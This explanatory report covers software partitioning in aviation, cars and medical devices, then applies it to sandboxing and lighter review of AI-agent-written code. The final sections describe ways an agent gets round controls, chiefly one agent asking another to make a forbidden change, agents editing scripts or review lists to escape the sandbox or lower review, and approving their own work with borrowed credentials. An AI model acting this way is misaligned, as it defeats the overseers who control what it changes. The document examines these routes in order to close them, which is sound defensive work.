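If no software on the processor is above Level C and the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning, the developer can skip the interference analysis but must test the applications together. This option is not available when Level A flight controls share the processor with a Level C maintenance program.

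Testing those two programs together would not be enough to keep the maintenance program at Level C. Testing would show that the flight controls meet their deadlines while the maintenance program behaves normally, but a fault in the maintenance program could make it use the memory far more heavily than it did in the tests. The developer needs a limit that holds whatever the maintenance program does.

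Sharp and colleagues say the guidance deliberately sets out what the developer must achieve but not how. They held workshops to develop questions that assessors and developers could use for each objective. They also report that British defence authorities still treat safety-critical multicore processors as novel.

### Finding the interference channels

Mutuel and colleagues argued that engineers can no longer claim to find every interference channel through bottom-up analysis alone, in which they examine each part of the processor that two cores could share. Modern processors are too complex, and manufacturers do not disclose the internal design of some components, so engineers cannot list every path through those components.

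They recommended starting with a top-down analysis. Engineers look at the aircraft functions and decide which programs run on which cores, when they run and which parts of the processor they use. These choices define the usage domain, the limited set of ways this aircraft will use the processor. If no program uses a particular network controller, for example, the engineers can leave out the paths through it. This limits the parts they have to examine in the bottom-up analysis.

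A claim to have found every channel then holds only within that domain. If a later version of the software uses the network controller, the engineers have to examine the paths they left out. The FAA similarly tells developers to reassess whether and how its guidance applies when they activate another core or add Level A, B or C software.

For each path on which interference actually occurs, Mutuel and colleagues compared its effect with an agreed time penalty. In the earlier example, the task needs 6 of its 10 milliseconds, so it can tolerate a penalty of up to 4 milliseconds. The table uses invented cases to illustrate their four categories.

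| Category | Meaning | Possible case | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The delay has a known limit within the penalty | Other cores add at most 3 milliseconds | None needed |
| Unacceptable | The delay has a known limit above the penalty | Other cores add up to 6 milliseconds | Mitigation |
| Unbounded | Nobody can establish a limit | Tests found 3 milliseconds, but an undocumented component might cause more | Mitigation |
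| Faulty | The interference makes the processor malfunction | An overloaded connection loses a message | Safety analysis with the manufacturer, and mitigation |

The acceptable and unbounded cases could produce identical test results, with a longest delay of 3 milliseconds in both. The difference is that in the acceptable case, the engineers can explain why the delay will never be longer.

Delays can also add up. If one channel can delay the task by 3 milliseconds and another by 2, each delay is within the 4-millisecond penalty, but their total of 5 exceeds it and would make the task take 11 milliseconds. Engineers have to compare the combined delay with the penalty unless they can show that the two delays cannot occur in the same run.

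### Testing the mitigations

The simplest mitigation is to leave the other cores idle while the flight controls run, but this wastes most of the processor. Language and scheduling rules can remove some channels with less waste. In *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada*, Ruiz, who works for the Ada tool vendor AdaCore, recommends fixing each task to one core, giving it a fixed priority and restricting how tasks wait for each other. These rules make the timing more predictable, but tasks running at the same time on different cores can still compete for the cache and memory.

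Cache partitioning reserves part of the shared cache for particular cores or programs. In a software version called cache colouring, the operating system or hypervisor chooses each program's memory addresses so that its data is stored in a separate part of the cache. This works only if the processor maps addresses to the cache in a simple enough pattern. Some processors can instead divide the cache in hardware.

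*Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of hardware cache partitioning on three computer boards. Arm's shared unit connects up to eight cores but divides their common cache into at most four partitions, so some cores must share a partition when all eight are active. The researchers ran image-processing programs while a memory-heavy program ran on other cores. They measured running times first without partitioning and then with it, varying how the cache was divided and how much memory the interfering program used. They used the processor's built-in counters to help work out what caused the differences in running time.

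Partitioning protected the programs, but how well depended strongly on the type and intensity of the interference. Two automatic processor features could affect the result considerably. Prefetching loads data before a program requests it, which creates extra memory traffic. Write-streaming sends large writes past the shared cache. A program that copies large blocks of data could therefore compete for main memory even if it never uses the flight controls' part of the cache.

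A bandwidth limit addresses that competition. MemGuard, for example, gives each core a budget of memory accesses for a fixed period and holds the core back when it reaches the budget. To test such a limit, an engineer can run a program that requests memory continuously and check with the processor's counters that the core stops at its budget. The engineer then measures the flight controls while every other core uses its full budget. The length of the period also matters, because a core that may make 10,000 accesses every millisecond could make most of them in one burst and cause a longer delay than an engineer would expect from the average rate.

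Repeating each test with the mitigation switched off helps show whether the mitigation works. If the 6-millisecond task takes 8 milliseconds with cache partitioning and 12 without it, the partitioning is reducing interference. If it takes 8 milliseconds both times, the interfering program was probably too mild to test the partitioning.

Mitigations also have drawbacks. Suppose that limiting the task to half the cache increases its running time on an idle machine from 6 milliseconds to 7, but keeps it to at most 8.4 milliseconds, within its time window, when the other cores are busy. The smaller cache also makes the task fetch more from main memory, so it may reach its bandwidth limit sooner. Costa and colleagues warned that cache partitioning and bandwidth limits can conflict in this way, so engineers have to test them together.

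The number of combinations grows quickly. For two virtual machines, Costa and colleagues counted 84 setups from 12 types of interference and seven ways to divide the cache, and left out bandwidth limits to keep the number manageable. If each machine could have any of five budgets and four periods, there would be 20 settings per machine and 400 for the pair. The total would be

84 × 400 = 33,600 setups.

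At one minute each, the tests would take more than 23 days, and would cover only one version of the software.

Because engineers may miss an interference channel, the guidance also suggests a safety net that is independent of the multicore processor. Engineers design it on the assumption that part of the system will malfunction, whatever the cause. For example, a separate device might detect that the flight controls have stopped sending commands on time and switch to a backup computer. This limits the harm from an unknown channel, but the backup has to be safe enough for the aircraft to rely on.

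### What a passing test can show

One failed test disproves a claim of isolation. If the maintenance program changes a single byte of the flight controls' data, the memory protection does not work in that configuration. A measured slowdown gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Costa and colleagues recorded a time of 9.83 milliseconds for susan-c, so it can take that long on their board, but another pattern of memory use might slow it further.

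Even many successful runs provide limited assurance. If a task meets its deadline in all of *n* independent runs, the chance of a miss in each run is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Even if every message had arrived on time in the railway study's 35 measurements, the chance of a miss could therefore still be as high as about one in 12.

A task that runs every 10 milliseconds would need about 347 days of testing to complete 3 billion runs. If it never missed a deadline, the chance of a miss would be below about one in a billion per run. But at 100 runs a second, that rate would mean a miss about once every 2,800 hours. The calculation also assumes that the tests produce the same interference as real flights, which is hard to know when an unforeseen fault causes the interference.

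Simulation is a poor substitute for tests on the actual processor in its final configuration, because the simulator's developers may not know how the processor's proprietary parts work. The FAA considers such tests more likely to find errors. For a platform without robust partitioning, it asks for both an analysis and a test of any execution time that interference could affect. If the analysis gives a limit of 9.5 milliseconds and a test run takes 9.7, the analysis is wrong. If the longest run takes 8 milliseconds, the limit may be right, but the developer still has to explain why no run could exceed it.

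## Certified systems and isolation failures in service

Systems in service run far longer than any test and encounter faults that no tester anticipated. Most public evidence about these systems comes from developers describing those that passed certification and from regulators ordering repairs.

### A helicopter computer with three software levels

*Software partitioning for safety-critical airborne systems in practice* (Keuning, 2000), from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, describes a certified helicopter computer that manages the flight displays and the data they use. Corruption of some of that data could be catastrophic, so the software that handles it had to meet Level A of DO-178B. Other components were at Levels B and E, and all the components ran on one Intel 386EX processor.

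The developers considered bringing everything up to Level A, which might have been cheaper at first because the components at lower levels were fairly small. They chose partitioning mainly because, without it, later changes such as a new Level E maintenance feature would need Level A work.

The developers reserved the processor's privileged mode for a small kernel and ran everything else in ordinary mode. The kernel uses the memory management unit to give each software level its own access rights. Software can read data at any level but can write only to data at its own level, so a fault in a Level E component cannot overwrite Level A data. Level A software may still read a wrong value from a lower level, but Keuning reported that the developers had verified that invalid data could not cause an uncontrolled failure.

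Only Level A software can use the kernel to run a component at another level. This prevents a Level B component from starting Level E software, which must not run in flight. To make the switch, the kernel saves the state of the Level A software, changes access rights, runs the component and then switches back.

The processor had two kinds of memory protection. Segmentation, which can protect areas of any size, slowed the software by up to 50%, enough to rule out partitioning. Paging slowed it by less than 5% but protects memory only in blocks of 4 kilobytes. For example, if a 2-kilobyte memory chip held both Level A settings and a Level E log, paging could not protect them separately. The developers checked their small special-purpose memories and found no serious problem.

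Keuning reported these costs for the finished system:

| Resource | Cost of partitioning |
|---|---|
| Processor time | About 1% |
| Permanent memory | About 20 kilobytes on 496, or 4% |
| Working memory | About 20 kilobytes on 512, or 4% |
| Development effort | About 1% of the total |

Keuning wrote that the verification work saved, especially on later changes, easily made up for the extra development effort, but gave no figure for the saving. The paper is therefore better evidence that partitioning can be cheap than that it saves a lot of money.

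Keuning cited three conditions from Di Vito's work as evidence of isolation. Software in a partition must be unable to bypass the kernel, it must be unable to tamper with the kernel, and the kernel must meet the requirements for the most critical software on the computer. Keuning stated that the design satisfied all three but published no test results. The paper also does not explain how the kernel would stop a Level B or Level E component that never returned control. The certification authority approved the system, so it may have seen evidence that the paper omits.

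### The Boeing 787's shared platform

The Boeing 787 uses partitioning on a much larger scale. The security company IOActive (2020) described two computer cabinets, each with eight processing modules that run applications in partitions based on ARINC 653. *Safety-Critical Software Development for Integrated Modular Avionics*, Parkinson's paper for the supplier Wind River, lists the 787's core system among the users of the company's VxWorks 653 operating system. A common data network carries all flight-critical data, including airspeed and altitude.

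The 787's design also connected passengers' entertainment and internet systems to networks that earlier aircraft had kept isolated. Existing safety rules and assessment methods did not cover unauthorised access to those networks, so the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2008) added a requirement for the aircraft. The design had to protect two other domains from all accidental or malicious changes, and all adverse effects, originating in the passenger domain. One contains flight control and navigation, and the other contains the airline's business and administrative systems.

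Airbus objected that the word "all" allowed no remaining weakness. It argued that only physical separation could meet such a rule, which would forbid even a shared satellite link. It proposed accepting weaknesses if a risk assessment showed that they did not make the aircraft unsafe. The FAA confirmed that it meant to allow none, but replied that systems could share resources without giving unauthorised users access. Its requirement is closer to CAST's strict protection than to safe protection, which tolerates interference that does no harm.

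Airbus also asked for general guidance on how to comply. The FAA said detailed criteria existed for the 787 but did not include them in the notice. Because the special conditions were part of the certification basis, the aircraft's approval implies that the FAA accepted Boeing's evidence. Outsiders cannot tell from the notice which analyses and tests persuaded the FAA.

Later faults in the 787 show that a shared platform can endanger several functions without a breach of its partitions. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) ordered airlines to switch the aircraft's power off and on at intervals. After 51 days of continuous power, the core system could lose its check for out-of-date messages on the common data network. If a network switch also failed, both pilots could see false altitude or airspeed readings that looked valid. The FAA estimated that each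 restart would cost $85 and called the order an interim measure.

In this failure, old data would arrive through a permitted channel, and the check that should reject it would be missing. This could happen even with the memory and time boundaries between partitions all working. Many functions relied on that one check, so its loss could cause misleading attitude, altitude, airspeed and engine readings.

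Separate computers can also fail together. In another directive with the same title, from January 2020, the FAA cited an earlier report that all three of the 787's flight control modules might reset simultaneously after 22 days of continuous power. The agency had ordered regular restarts in 2016. Separating the modules would not protect against this fault because it could affect all three at once.

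### The dispute over the 787's networks

In 2019, Ruben Santamarta of IOActive analysed part of the 787's software, which he had found on a publicly accessible server. He claimed that the Crew Information Service/Maintenance System, which runs maintenance applications and the pilots' electronic manuals, contained memory-corruption faults (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787*, 2019). IOActive's *Arm IDA and Cross Check* (2019) claimed that an attacker could plausibly reach the avionics network from passenger systems, or even from outside the aircraft.

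Boeing denied that the scenarios could affect any critical or essential system. According to Dark Reading's *Boeing 787 On-Board Network Vulnerable to Remote Hacking, Researcher Says*, the company and its partners tested the claims in laboratories and on an aircraft, and concluded that other network defences would block an attack. A Boeing engineer told The Register (2019) that the faults had since been fixed and would not have allowed anyone to take over the avionics network.

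Santamarta had no 787 to test, so he could not confirm that an attacker could reach the avionics. Professional Security reported this limitation, along with the FAA's statement that it was "satisfied with the assessment of the issue." Boeing's evidence on this point is stronger because it tested a complete aircraft, while Santamarta worked from part of the code. But Boeing made the aircraft, and independent engineers would need its test records to check its conclusion.

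Those records are hard to obtain. Santamarta's own account (Reversemode, 2022) says that Boeing required a non-disclosure agreement before technical discussions, and that none followed once it was signed. But Boeing said it had worked with IOActive to understand the research.

Boeing's denial also leaves open whether a passenger could breach the FAA's special conditions without reaching the avionics. Those conditions protect the airline's systems, as well as the flight controls, from the passenger domain. If the crew information system is one of those airline systems, a passenger who corrupted it would breach the conditions. IOActive alleged that an attacker could cross the boundary through permitted connections between networks, by way of a weak component. No public evidence shows that anyone has done so on a real 787.

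### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, a magazine described how the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had remotely taken control of functions in a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment unit. They could affect the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles that month.

FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's own chronology, lists two configuration errors. The company had unintentionally left a communications port open, which let the radio accept commands from unknown senders. The radio's firewall also allowed most connections by default. A contractor found the weakness in January 2014. Fiat Chrysler corrected the port and firewall in new 2015 models from July 2014 but did not release an update for the 2013 and 2014 models until July 2015.

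Closing the port would have kept these attackers out of the radio, but it would not have stopped a compromised radio from affecting the rest of the car. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the American road-safety regulator's closing report, an attacker who got in could manipulate vehicle controls after working out how the networked control modules operated. The outer boundary was wrongly configured, and the separation between the radio and the vehicle controls was missing or too weak.

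Harman, which made the radios, also supplied similar units to other carmakers. Hackett (2016), in *Jeep Hacking Defect Found Not to Affect Volkswagen and Audi*, reported that regulators found no reason to suspect the same vulnerabilities in those vehicles. Audi and Bentley had divided the units' communications into separate domains, and their units interacted with other vehicle networks differently. The regulators relied on technical information from the companies, which is weaker evidence than a successful test of the vehicles. Still, the finding shows that a component's supplier cannot establish isolation alone, because isolation depends on how each carmaker connects the component.

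The mobile network provider blocked access to the open port, and Fiat Chrysler issued software that made the firewall refuse connections by default. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 recalled vehicles (98.6%) as remedied. The company's chronology describes repairs that restrict access to the radio, but none that separates the radio from the vehicle controls. If an attacker later reached the radio through another weakness, those repairs might not protect the brakes.

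NHTSA reviewed 30 reports in which owners suspected hacking or theft and confirmed none of them as hacking. Owners had submitted 26 of them after the magazine article. Fiat Chrysler agreed to conduct a recall but maintained that the vulnerability was not a safety defect under American law. NHTSA closed its inquiry without ruling out a defect.

### A ventilator that could stop over a data setting

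The bellavista 1000 and 1000e ventilators can exchange data with a hospital's other systems. In software versions 6.0.1600.0 and later, selecting HL7, a standard format for hospital data, could make software tasks conflict over memory. The ventilator could then sound an alarm and stop ventilating the patient.

FDA's *Vyaire Medical Recalls bellavista 1000 and 1000e Series Ventilators* classifies this recall as Class I, the most serious type. The recall covered 2,605 devices in the United States, and the notice lists 18 complaints, seven injuries and no deaths. Vyaire had announced that it knew of no harm to patients.

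According to Vyaire, the alarm meant that the user interface controller had lost contact with the ventilation controller. The memory conflict suggests that the boundary between software tasks was missing or ineffective. The effect seems to have spread to the ventilation controller through the link between the two, although Vyaire did not explain why losing the link could stop ventilation. Separate controllers protect the patient only if the ventilation controller can continue safely without the user interface controller.

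The same ventilators handled a different fault better. In a 2023 recall, the FDA reported that the touchscreen application could stop responding, but that the ventilator would sound an alarm and continue supporting the patient's breathing with its previous settings.

Vyaire told hospitals to switch off the HL7 setting immediately and to install a software correction when it became available. Hospitals also had to check patient profiles stored in the ventilator, because loading an old one could switch HL7 on again. The temporary fix therefore depended on staff finding every profile with HL7 switched on.

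The FDA's recall database lists the cause as software change control, which suggests that a software change introduced the conflict. The case fits IEC 62304's warning about incidents after maintenance. The recall notices show that a less critical function could disable a critical one. They do not give the safety class of the data-exchange software or show that Vyaire had relied on segregation to lower a component's class.

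### How far these cases can be generalised

Nobody can calculate a failure rate for isolation from these cases, because the public record leaves out many successes and some failures. If a kernel blocks a stray write in flight, the flight controls continue normally and no accident investigator becomes involved. Developers have little reason to publish accounts of partitioning that failed certification.

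A fleet with no partition breaches may still have tested its partitions very little. If a maintenance program attempts a forbidden write once every million flight hours, the memory protection faces only 10 attempts in 10 million hours. If it blocks all 10, and the attempts are independent, its chance of failing on any one attempt could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. Engineers need the number of blocked attempts to judge the protection, but the public accounts of these systems do not include it.

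Research into attacks can show that a route through the isolation exists, but not how often an accidental fault would follow it. Miller and Valasek searched for and found a route from the Jeep's radio to its controls, but a faulty radio may only very rarely send a valid braking command by chance. Conversely, protection that works against accidental faults may fail against someone who looks for its weakest point. AI coding agents may resemble attackers in this respect, since they can try another route when the first one fails.

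The ventilator recall is the most direct evidence here of the danger that segregation should prevent. It involved an accidental software fault, an ordinary setting and reported injuries, whereas the Jeep and 787 research involved deliberate attempts to get past the isolation.

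## Isolation as a reason for lighter review of AI-written changes

Software teams that use AI coding agents are running short of reviewers. At Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. A sandbox might seem to justify a lighter review of some changes, much as partitioning can justify a lower software level.

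### Two things called sandboxing

Suppose an agent works in a sandbox where it can write only to its own copy of a company's code. The sandbox would block a command to delete the developer's other files. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the shared repository. Someone merges it, and the company installs the new version on a server that can read every customer's records. The code now runs with the server's permissions, and the agent's sandbox no longer restricts it.

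The sandbox protected the developer's computer while the agent worked, but it could not protect the company from a mistake in the code. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, warns that any isolation that lets the agent write to a project also lets it modify that project's code.

Protecting the customers requires a different kind of sandbox, which restricts what the new code can reach once it is running. Only this kind corresponds to partitioning. An autopilot's software level depends on what the autopilot could do to the aircraft, so securing the computer engineers used to write the software would not change the level.

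### How developers restrict the agent

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use the operating system to limit what the agent's commands can do. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can by default write to the project's directory, a temporary directory and any others the user has added. It has no direct connection to the network, so its requests go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list. The same limits apply to any programs the command starts.

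Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why an agent needs limits on both file and network access. A compromised agent with unrestricted network access could send out a secret key it found on the disk. If its file access were unrestricted instead, it could change the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default, and on a developer's computer it can usually write only to the current workspace. The cloud version runs in an isolated container on OpenAI's machines. Setup scripts install the software the project needs, using the network and any passwords or keys the user has supplied. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts work.

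The cloud version of Claude Code runs in a virtual machine, which Anthropic considers the strongest form of separation because the machine has its own kernel. The user's GitHub credentials stay outside it. To upload code, the agent uses a limited credential to contact a proxy, which can check that the upload goes to the permitted branch (a separate line of work in the repository) before attaching the real credential. If the team has given the agent a different branch from the one customers receive, a faulty agent therefore cannot write directly to the customers' version.

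Anthropic says that Claude Code's local sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". It is off by default and covers only shell commands, so the agent's file-editing tools run outside it. If a program the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. It can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and some settings let it do so without asking. Sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials, unless the user restricts access.

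Users can test some of this themselves. Anthropic lists commands for the agent to try that should fail, such as creating a file in the user's home directory. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox. Both checks resemble the forbidden writes attempted in a partitioning test, but they test only the agent's sandbox and don't show what the code the agent writes could do on a server.

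### Where sandboxing already replaces human approval

Coding agents often stop to ask permission before they edit a file or run a command. In its own use of Claude Code, Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced these requests by 84%. Anthropic called the reduction safe but published no measurement of harm with it. The figure covers only approvals while the agent works, so a developer may have just as much finished code to review.

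The approvals that disappeared probably gave weak protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands were likely harmless, but people who almost always click "approve" may stop reading the requests.

In auto mode, a second AI model judges the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a practical reason for an alternative to sandboxing: someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. But Anthropic does not count the second model as an isolation boundary. If the model misclassifies a harmful command as harmless, the command runs, whereas a sandbox restricts the command however it is classified.

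OpenAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its own staff. Codex does routine work inside the sandbox without approval, and requests to cross the boundary go to a reviewing agent that can approve or stop them. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to fix the boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve more. Aircraft developers similarly put work into a kernel so that they can do less on the software it separates. However, OpenAI applies this approach to the agent's actions, so the merged code still needs its own justification for lighter review.

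### How developers restrict the deployed code

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that agent-written code can use any files, credentials and network connections its environment offers. It recommends running such code in isolated machines, using separate environments for work that must not share data, and allowing connections only to approved destinations.

A team can apply the same limits to part of a product. A reporting tool might run as a separate process, which protects other programs' memory, and have its own database account that can only read sales records. The database will then reject any attempt by the tool to change those records, whatever the tool's code contains.

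Other common precautions limit how many people a fault affects and for how long. With a feature flag, a team can switch a piece of code on or off without releasing a new version. In a staged release, the new version goes to a few servers first. Adams and colleagues describe this practice at Meta, where engineers then watch the system's logs so they can quickly roll back to the previous version.

Suppose a company produces 10,000 reports an hour and releases a faulty change to 1% of its servers. If engineers take half an hour to notice the fault and roll back, the number of bad reports is about

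10,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 50,

compared with 5,000 if every server had received the change. But if the faulty code deletes records from a database that all the servers share, every customer could lose data within a minute, even though 99% of the servers still run the old version. Rolling back restores the old code and leaves the records missing.

Feature flags have a similar weakness. Switched-off code normally does not run, but in some programming languages parts of it run as soon as the program loads the file containing it. The same pull request may also change code that the flag does not control. Somebody will eventually switch the flag on, and the code will then have the same access as the rest of the program.

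Separate processes and narrow permissions are therefore the closest equivalents of partitioning. Feature flags, staged releases and rollback are useful additions, especially against faults that engineers can notice quickly and undo.

### What published review policies require

A team can justify a lighter review by arguing that a change is unlikely to be wrong, or that it could do little harm if it were. Isolation supports only the second argument, and most published policies depend at least partly on the first.

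Meta's system, RADAR, combines the two in a risk score, which is a machine-learning model's prediction of whether a change will cause a problem such as a production incident. To skip human review, a change from one of Meta's AI tools must have a low enough score, satisfy fixed rules and pass a review by a language model. A change from a trusted source can qualify if its score is in the lowest half of all changes, while the limit for other sources is usually the lowest fifth.

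One of those sources, RACER, describes a system that writes code in a sandbox by following standard instructions called runbooks. Changes made with a runbook can skip review if, among other conditions, that runbook's changes have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. The sandbox doesn't affect whether a change can skip review. Under IEC 62304, by contrast, a good track record never lowers a safety class.

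Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, written by people and AI tools, and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of the difference may come from selection, since RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe and Meta did not assign changes to it at random. The result is still encouraging for low-risk work at a company with extensive testing and staged releases, but it does not show what would happen with a riskier change behind a good isolation boundary.

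At the web-hosting company Vercel, a language model labels each pull request for one large repository as high or low risk. High-risk subjects include authentication, payments and infrastructure, while low-risk changes include styling, documentation and code behind a switched-off feature flag (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*).

None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review had to be reversed, which puts the true reversal rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. Of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed, two were reversed. Engineers could still request a review, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Human review had not been very thorough beforehand, since people approved more than half of all changes without a comment.

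Vercel's classifier labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. Medical-device manufacturers must instead start from the highest class, because unclassified software counts as class C. Phamous and colleagues tuned the classifier to err towards the high-risk label, and it caught 92% of security changes and 93% of those affecting data integrity. Fixed rules also send a pull request to a person if it touches 100 or more files or a protected part of the repository. Even so, a change could be labelled low-risk if its danger is not visible in its text.

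In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, says AI writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. Anthropic divides its code into tiers by risk and requires human approval for some entire codebases. Elsewhere, AI reviewers can approve changes, and people check a sample that favours the riskier ones. Anthropic also restricts each agent's permissions and network access to limit the systems, data and people that a faulty change could harm.

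| Company | What can skip human approval | Role of isolation | Proof that isolation works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Changes that pass fixed rules, a risk score and AI review | RACER writes code in a sandbox, which does not affect eligibility | Not among the criteria |
| Vercel | Changes that a classifier labels low-risk | Code behind a switched-off flag counts as low-risk | Not among the criteria |
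| Anthropic | Changes in lower-risk code that AI reviewers approve | Limits on agents' access | Clinton describes no such requirement for a lower tier |

Anthropic comes closest to testing a boundary. Clinton mentions tests of rules that must always hold, for example, that one user can never read another's data. He does not say that code must pass these tests to enter a lower tier, but a team could easily add that condition.

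Other companies have started to assess how far a fault could spread. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes separate AI reviewers for blast radius, whether a change can be undone, and security and isolation between customers. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* describes a planned risk rating that would count the services a change affects. The rating would inform reviewers but not block or approve changes. An AI reviewer that reads the code and predicts that a boundary will hold provides something like the analysis in an aviation project, but an aircraft developer would also have to verify the boundary.

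### The DO-178C conditions in a code repository

Adams and colleagues, Phamous and colleagues and Clinton do not compare their policies with DO-178C or IEC 62304. The comparison below is an inference from the aviation conditions, and no authority has approved it for ordinary software. In this comparison, the part of the product that the agent changes corresponds to the less critical component.

| DO-178C requirement | Equivalent for a change | Possible check |
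|---|---|---|
| A component must not contaminate another's code, input and output, or stored data | The changed part cannot write to another service's files, memory or database | Attempt a forbidden write with the changed part's own credentials |
| A component may use the processor only during its scheduled period | The changed part cannot take the processor time, memory or connections that others need | Put it in an endless loop and measure the other services |
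| Failure of hardware that serves one component must not harm others | Failure of an outside service that only the changed part uses must not stop the others | Disconnect that service |
| Partitioning software needs at least the level of the most critical component it separates | Sandbox settings, build scripts, access rules and review rules get the strictest review | Submit a harmless edit to each as the agent, and see whether it can merge without the right person's approval |
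| Safety engineers must assess hardware that provides partitioning | The team assesses the cloud and code-hosting services that enforce its limits | Study the supplier's documents and test the settings in use |
| The developer must confirm that the partitioning holds | The team tests the limits before it lowers the review tier, and again when they change | Keep the results with the reason for the tier |
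| A more critical component must protect itself from bad data | The other service checks everything that it accepts from the changed part | Send it wrong, outdated and malformed data |

A website can usually tolerate short delays that flight controls could not, so most teams would not need fixed time slots, only a cap on processor time that leaves the other services enough capacity. Such a cap amounts to CAST's safe protection.

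The aviation conditions also don't cover confidentiality. Keuning's helicopter computer let software read data at any level. In a business system, however, a reporting tool that reads card numbers and sends them to a stranger does serious harm without writing to another component. The team therefore has to limit what the changed part can read and where it can connect.

### Closing the isolation mechanism to the agent

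The requirement on the partitioning software itself is the hardest to carry over to code repositories. Much of the isolation mechanism in an aircraft computer is a small kernel that application developers rarely touch, whereas in a repository the mechanism may be spread over many short text files that an agent can edit as easily as any others.

Sandbox settings determine what the agent can reach. Build scripts turn the code into an installed program, often using credentials for the company's servers. Access rules give each service its permissions, and review rules determine who must approve a change. Changing one line in any of these files can undo the isolation. For example, if a list of critical directories sets the review tier, an agent that removes the payments directory from the list lowers the tier for its later changes to that directory.

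Agent developers already protect some of these files. Anthropic prevents sandboxed commands from writing to Claude Code's settings and several other files that could run code or add tools, because a command that changed them could give itself more access. Users cannot exempt individual files from this protection and can only turn off all the file restrictions together. Codex makes its own configuration folder and the folder that holds the repository's history and settings read-only. Administrators can also set some Codex requirements that individual users cannot override. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* also makes the folder that defines the development container read-only and blocks files that usually contain secrets.

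Neither product's default list covers a project's ordinary build scripts, so the team has to protect those itself. In Claude Code, restricting shell commands may not be enough, because the file-editing tools have separate permission rules. Anthropic also warns that if a user lets a project script run outside the sandbox, Claude can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access.

The last check should therefore be in the repository, where the agent's local settings don't matter. GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number, so a rule that requires one approval may not involve a person. Anthropic recommends that every file have a human owner whose approval is required. The team should also cancel approvals when the code changes, prevent anyone from bypassing the rule, and keep the owners' credentials away from agents. An agent with an owner's credentials could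 approve its own work, and the record would show a human approval.

Limits on an agent also have to account for other agents it can contact. Clinton learned this when an agent without permission to change code asked another agent to make the change.

Some companies require human oversight when AI agents change the systems that check their work. Benjamin Stark of the software company Ona writes that its AI reviewer cannot approve changes to infrastructure, build configuration, authentication or audit logs, which all go to a person. Meta blocks runbooks with "test" in their names from merging automatically, to avoid changes to its test systems without human oversight.

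Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* takes nearly the opposite approach. The team normally requires a second person to review every change, but not low-risk changes that an AI has reviewed. These include configuration changes and simple fixes to build jobs and release processes. Some of them can give a service wider permissions or skip a test, though many are harmless. Under the aviation rule, even a small edit to a file that helps enforce the isolation would need the strictest review.

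Strict review of every build script would slow the useful maintenance that agents do on these files. A team could reduce the amount of strict review by keeping the trusted part small, as kernel designers do. It might put the permissions and release credentials in a separate repository that agents cannot write to, and leave only harmless build steps with the product's code.

### A report plugin beside a payments service

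Suppose an online shop has a payments service and a plugin that formats sales reports for managers, and an AI agent changes the plugin. The shop has three review tiers. In strict review, an engineer responsible for payments reads the whole change. In ordinary review, any engineer can do this. In light review, automated tests and an AI reviewer check the change, and people read a sample later.

| Arrangement | What a fault in the change could reach | Review tier |
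|---|---|---|
| The plugin runs inside the payments process | Payments and their data | Strict |
| The plugin runs separately, with tested read-only access | The reports | Light |
| The plugin runs separately, but the change also edits the build configuration | Payments, through the boundary itself | Strict |

In the shared process, a harmless-looking edit can alter a payment. The agent might set decimal arithmetic to six significant digits to line up the columns of a report. If the payments code shares that setting, a payment of $12,345.67 becomes $12,345.70. The plugin also has the payments service's credentials, and if it crashes, it could stop the payments service too. The plugin's function alone would justify only a light review, but it inherits the strict tier, even though the agent wrote the code in a sandbox. Rushby's self-test routine inherited the autopilot's level in the same way.

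When the plugin runs as a separate process, the same rounding mistake affects only the reports. Before using the light tier, the shop should try to change a test payment with the plugin's database account. The database should reject the change. The same command should succeed with the payments account, which shows that the test works.

Read-only access doesn't stop the plugin from slowing the database. If the database accepts 100 connections and the payments service needs up to 60, a faulty plugin that tries to open 50 would push demand to 110, and some payments could fail. Capping the plugin at 30 leaves 10 to spare. A few heavy queries could still slow the database, so the shop also needs to limit such queries or give the plugin a separate copy of the data. It should also block the plugin's connections to outside systems, because a fault could leak customers' records through them.

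The light tier also requires that the reports themselves can do little harm. If the shop's accountants use them for tax returns, a wrong total could be costly, and the plugin needs at least an ordinary review, however good the boundary is. If the payments service used the reports to decide whom to pay, the plugin might need strict review again.

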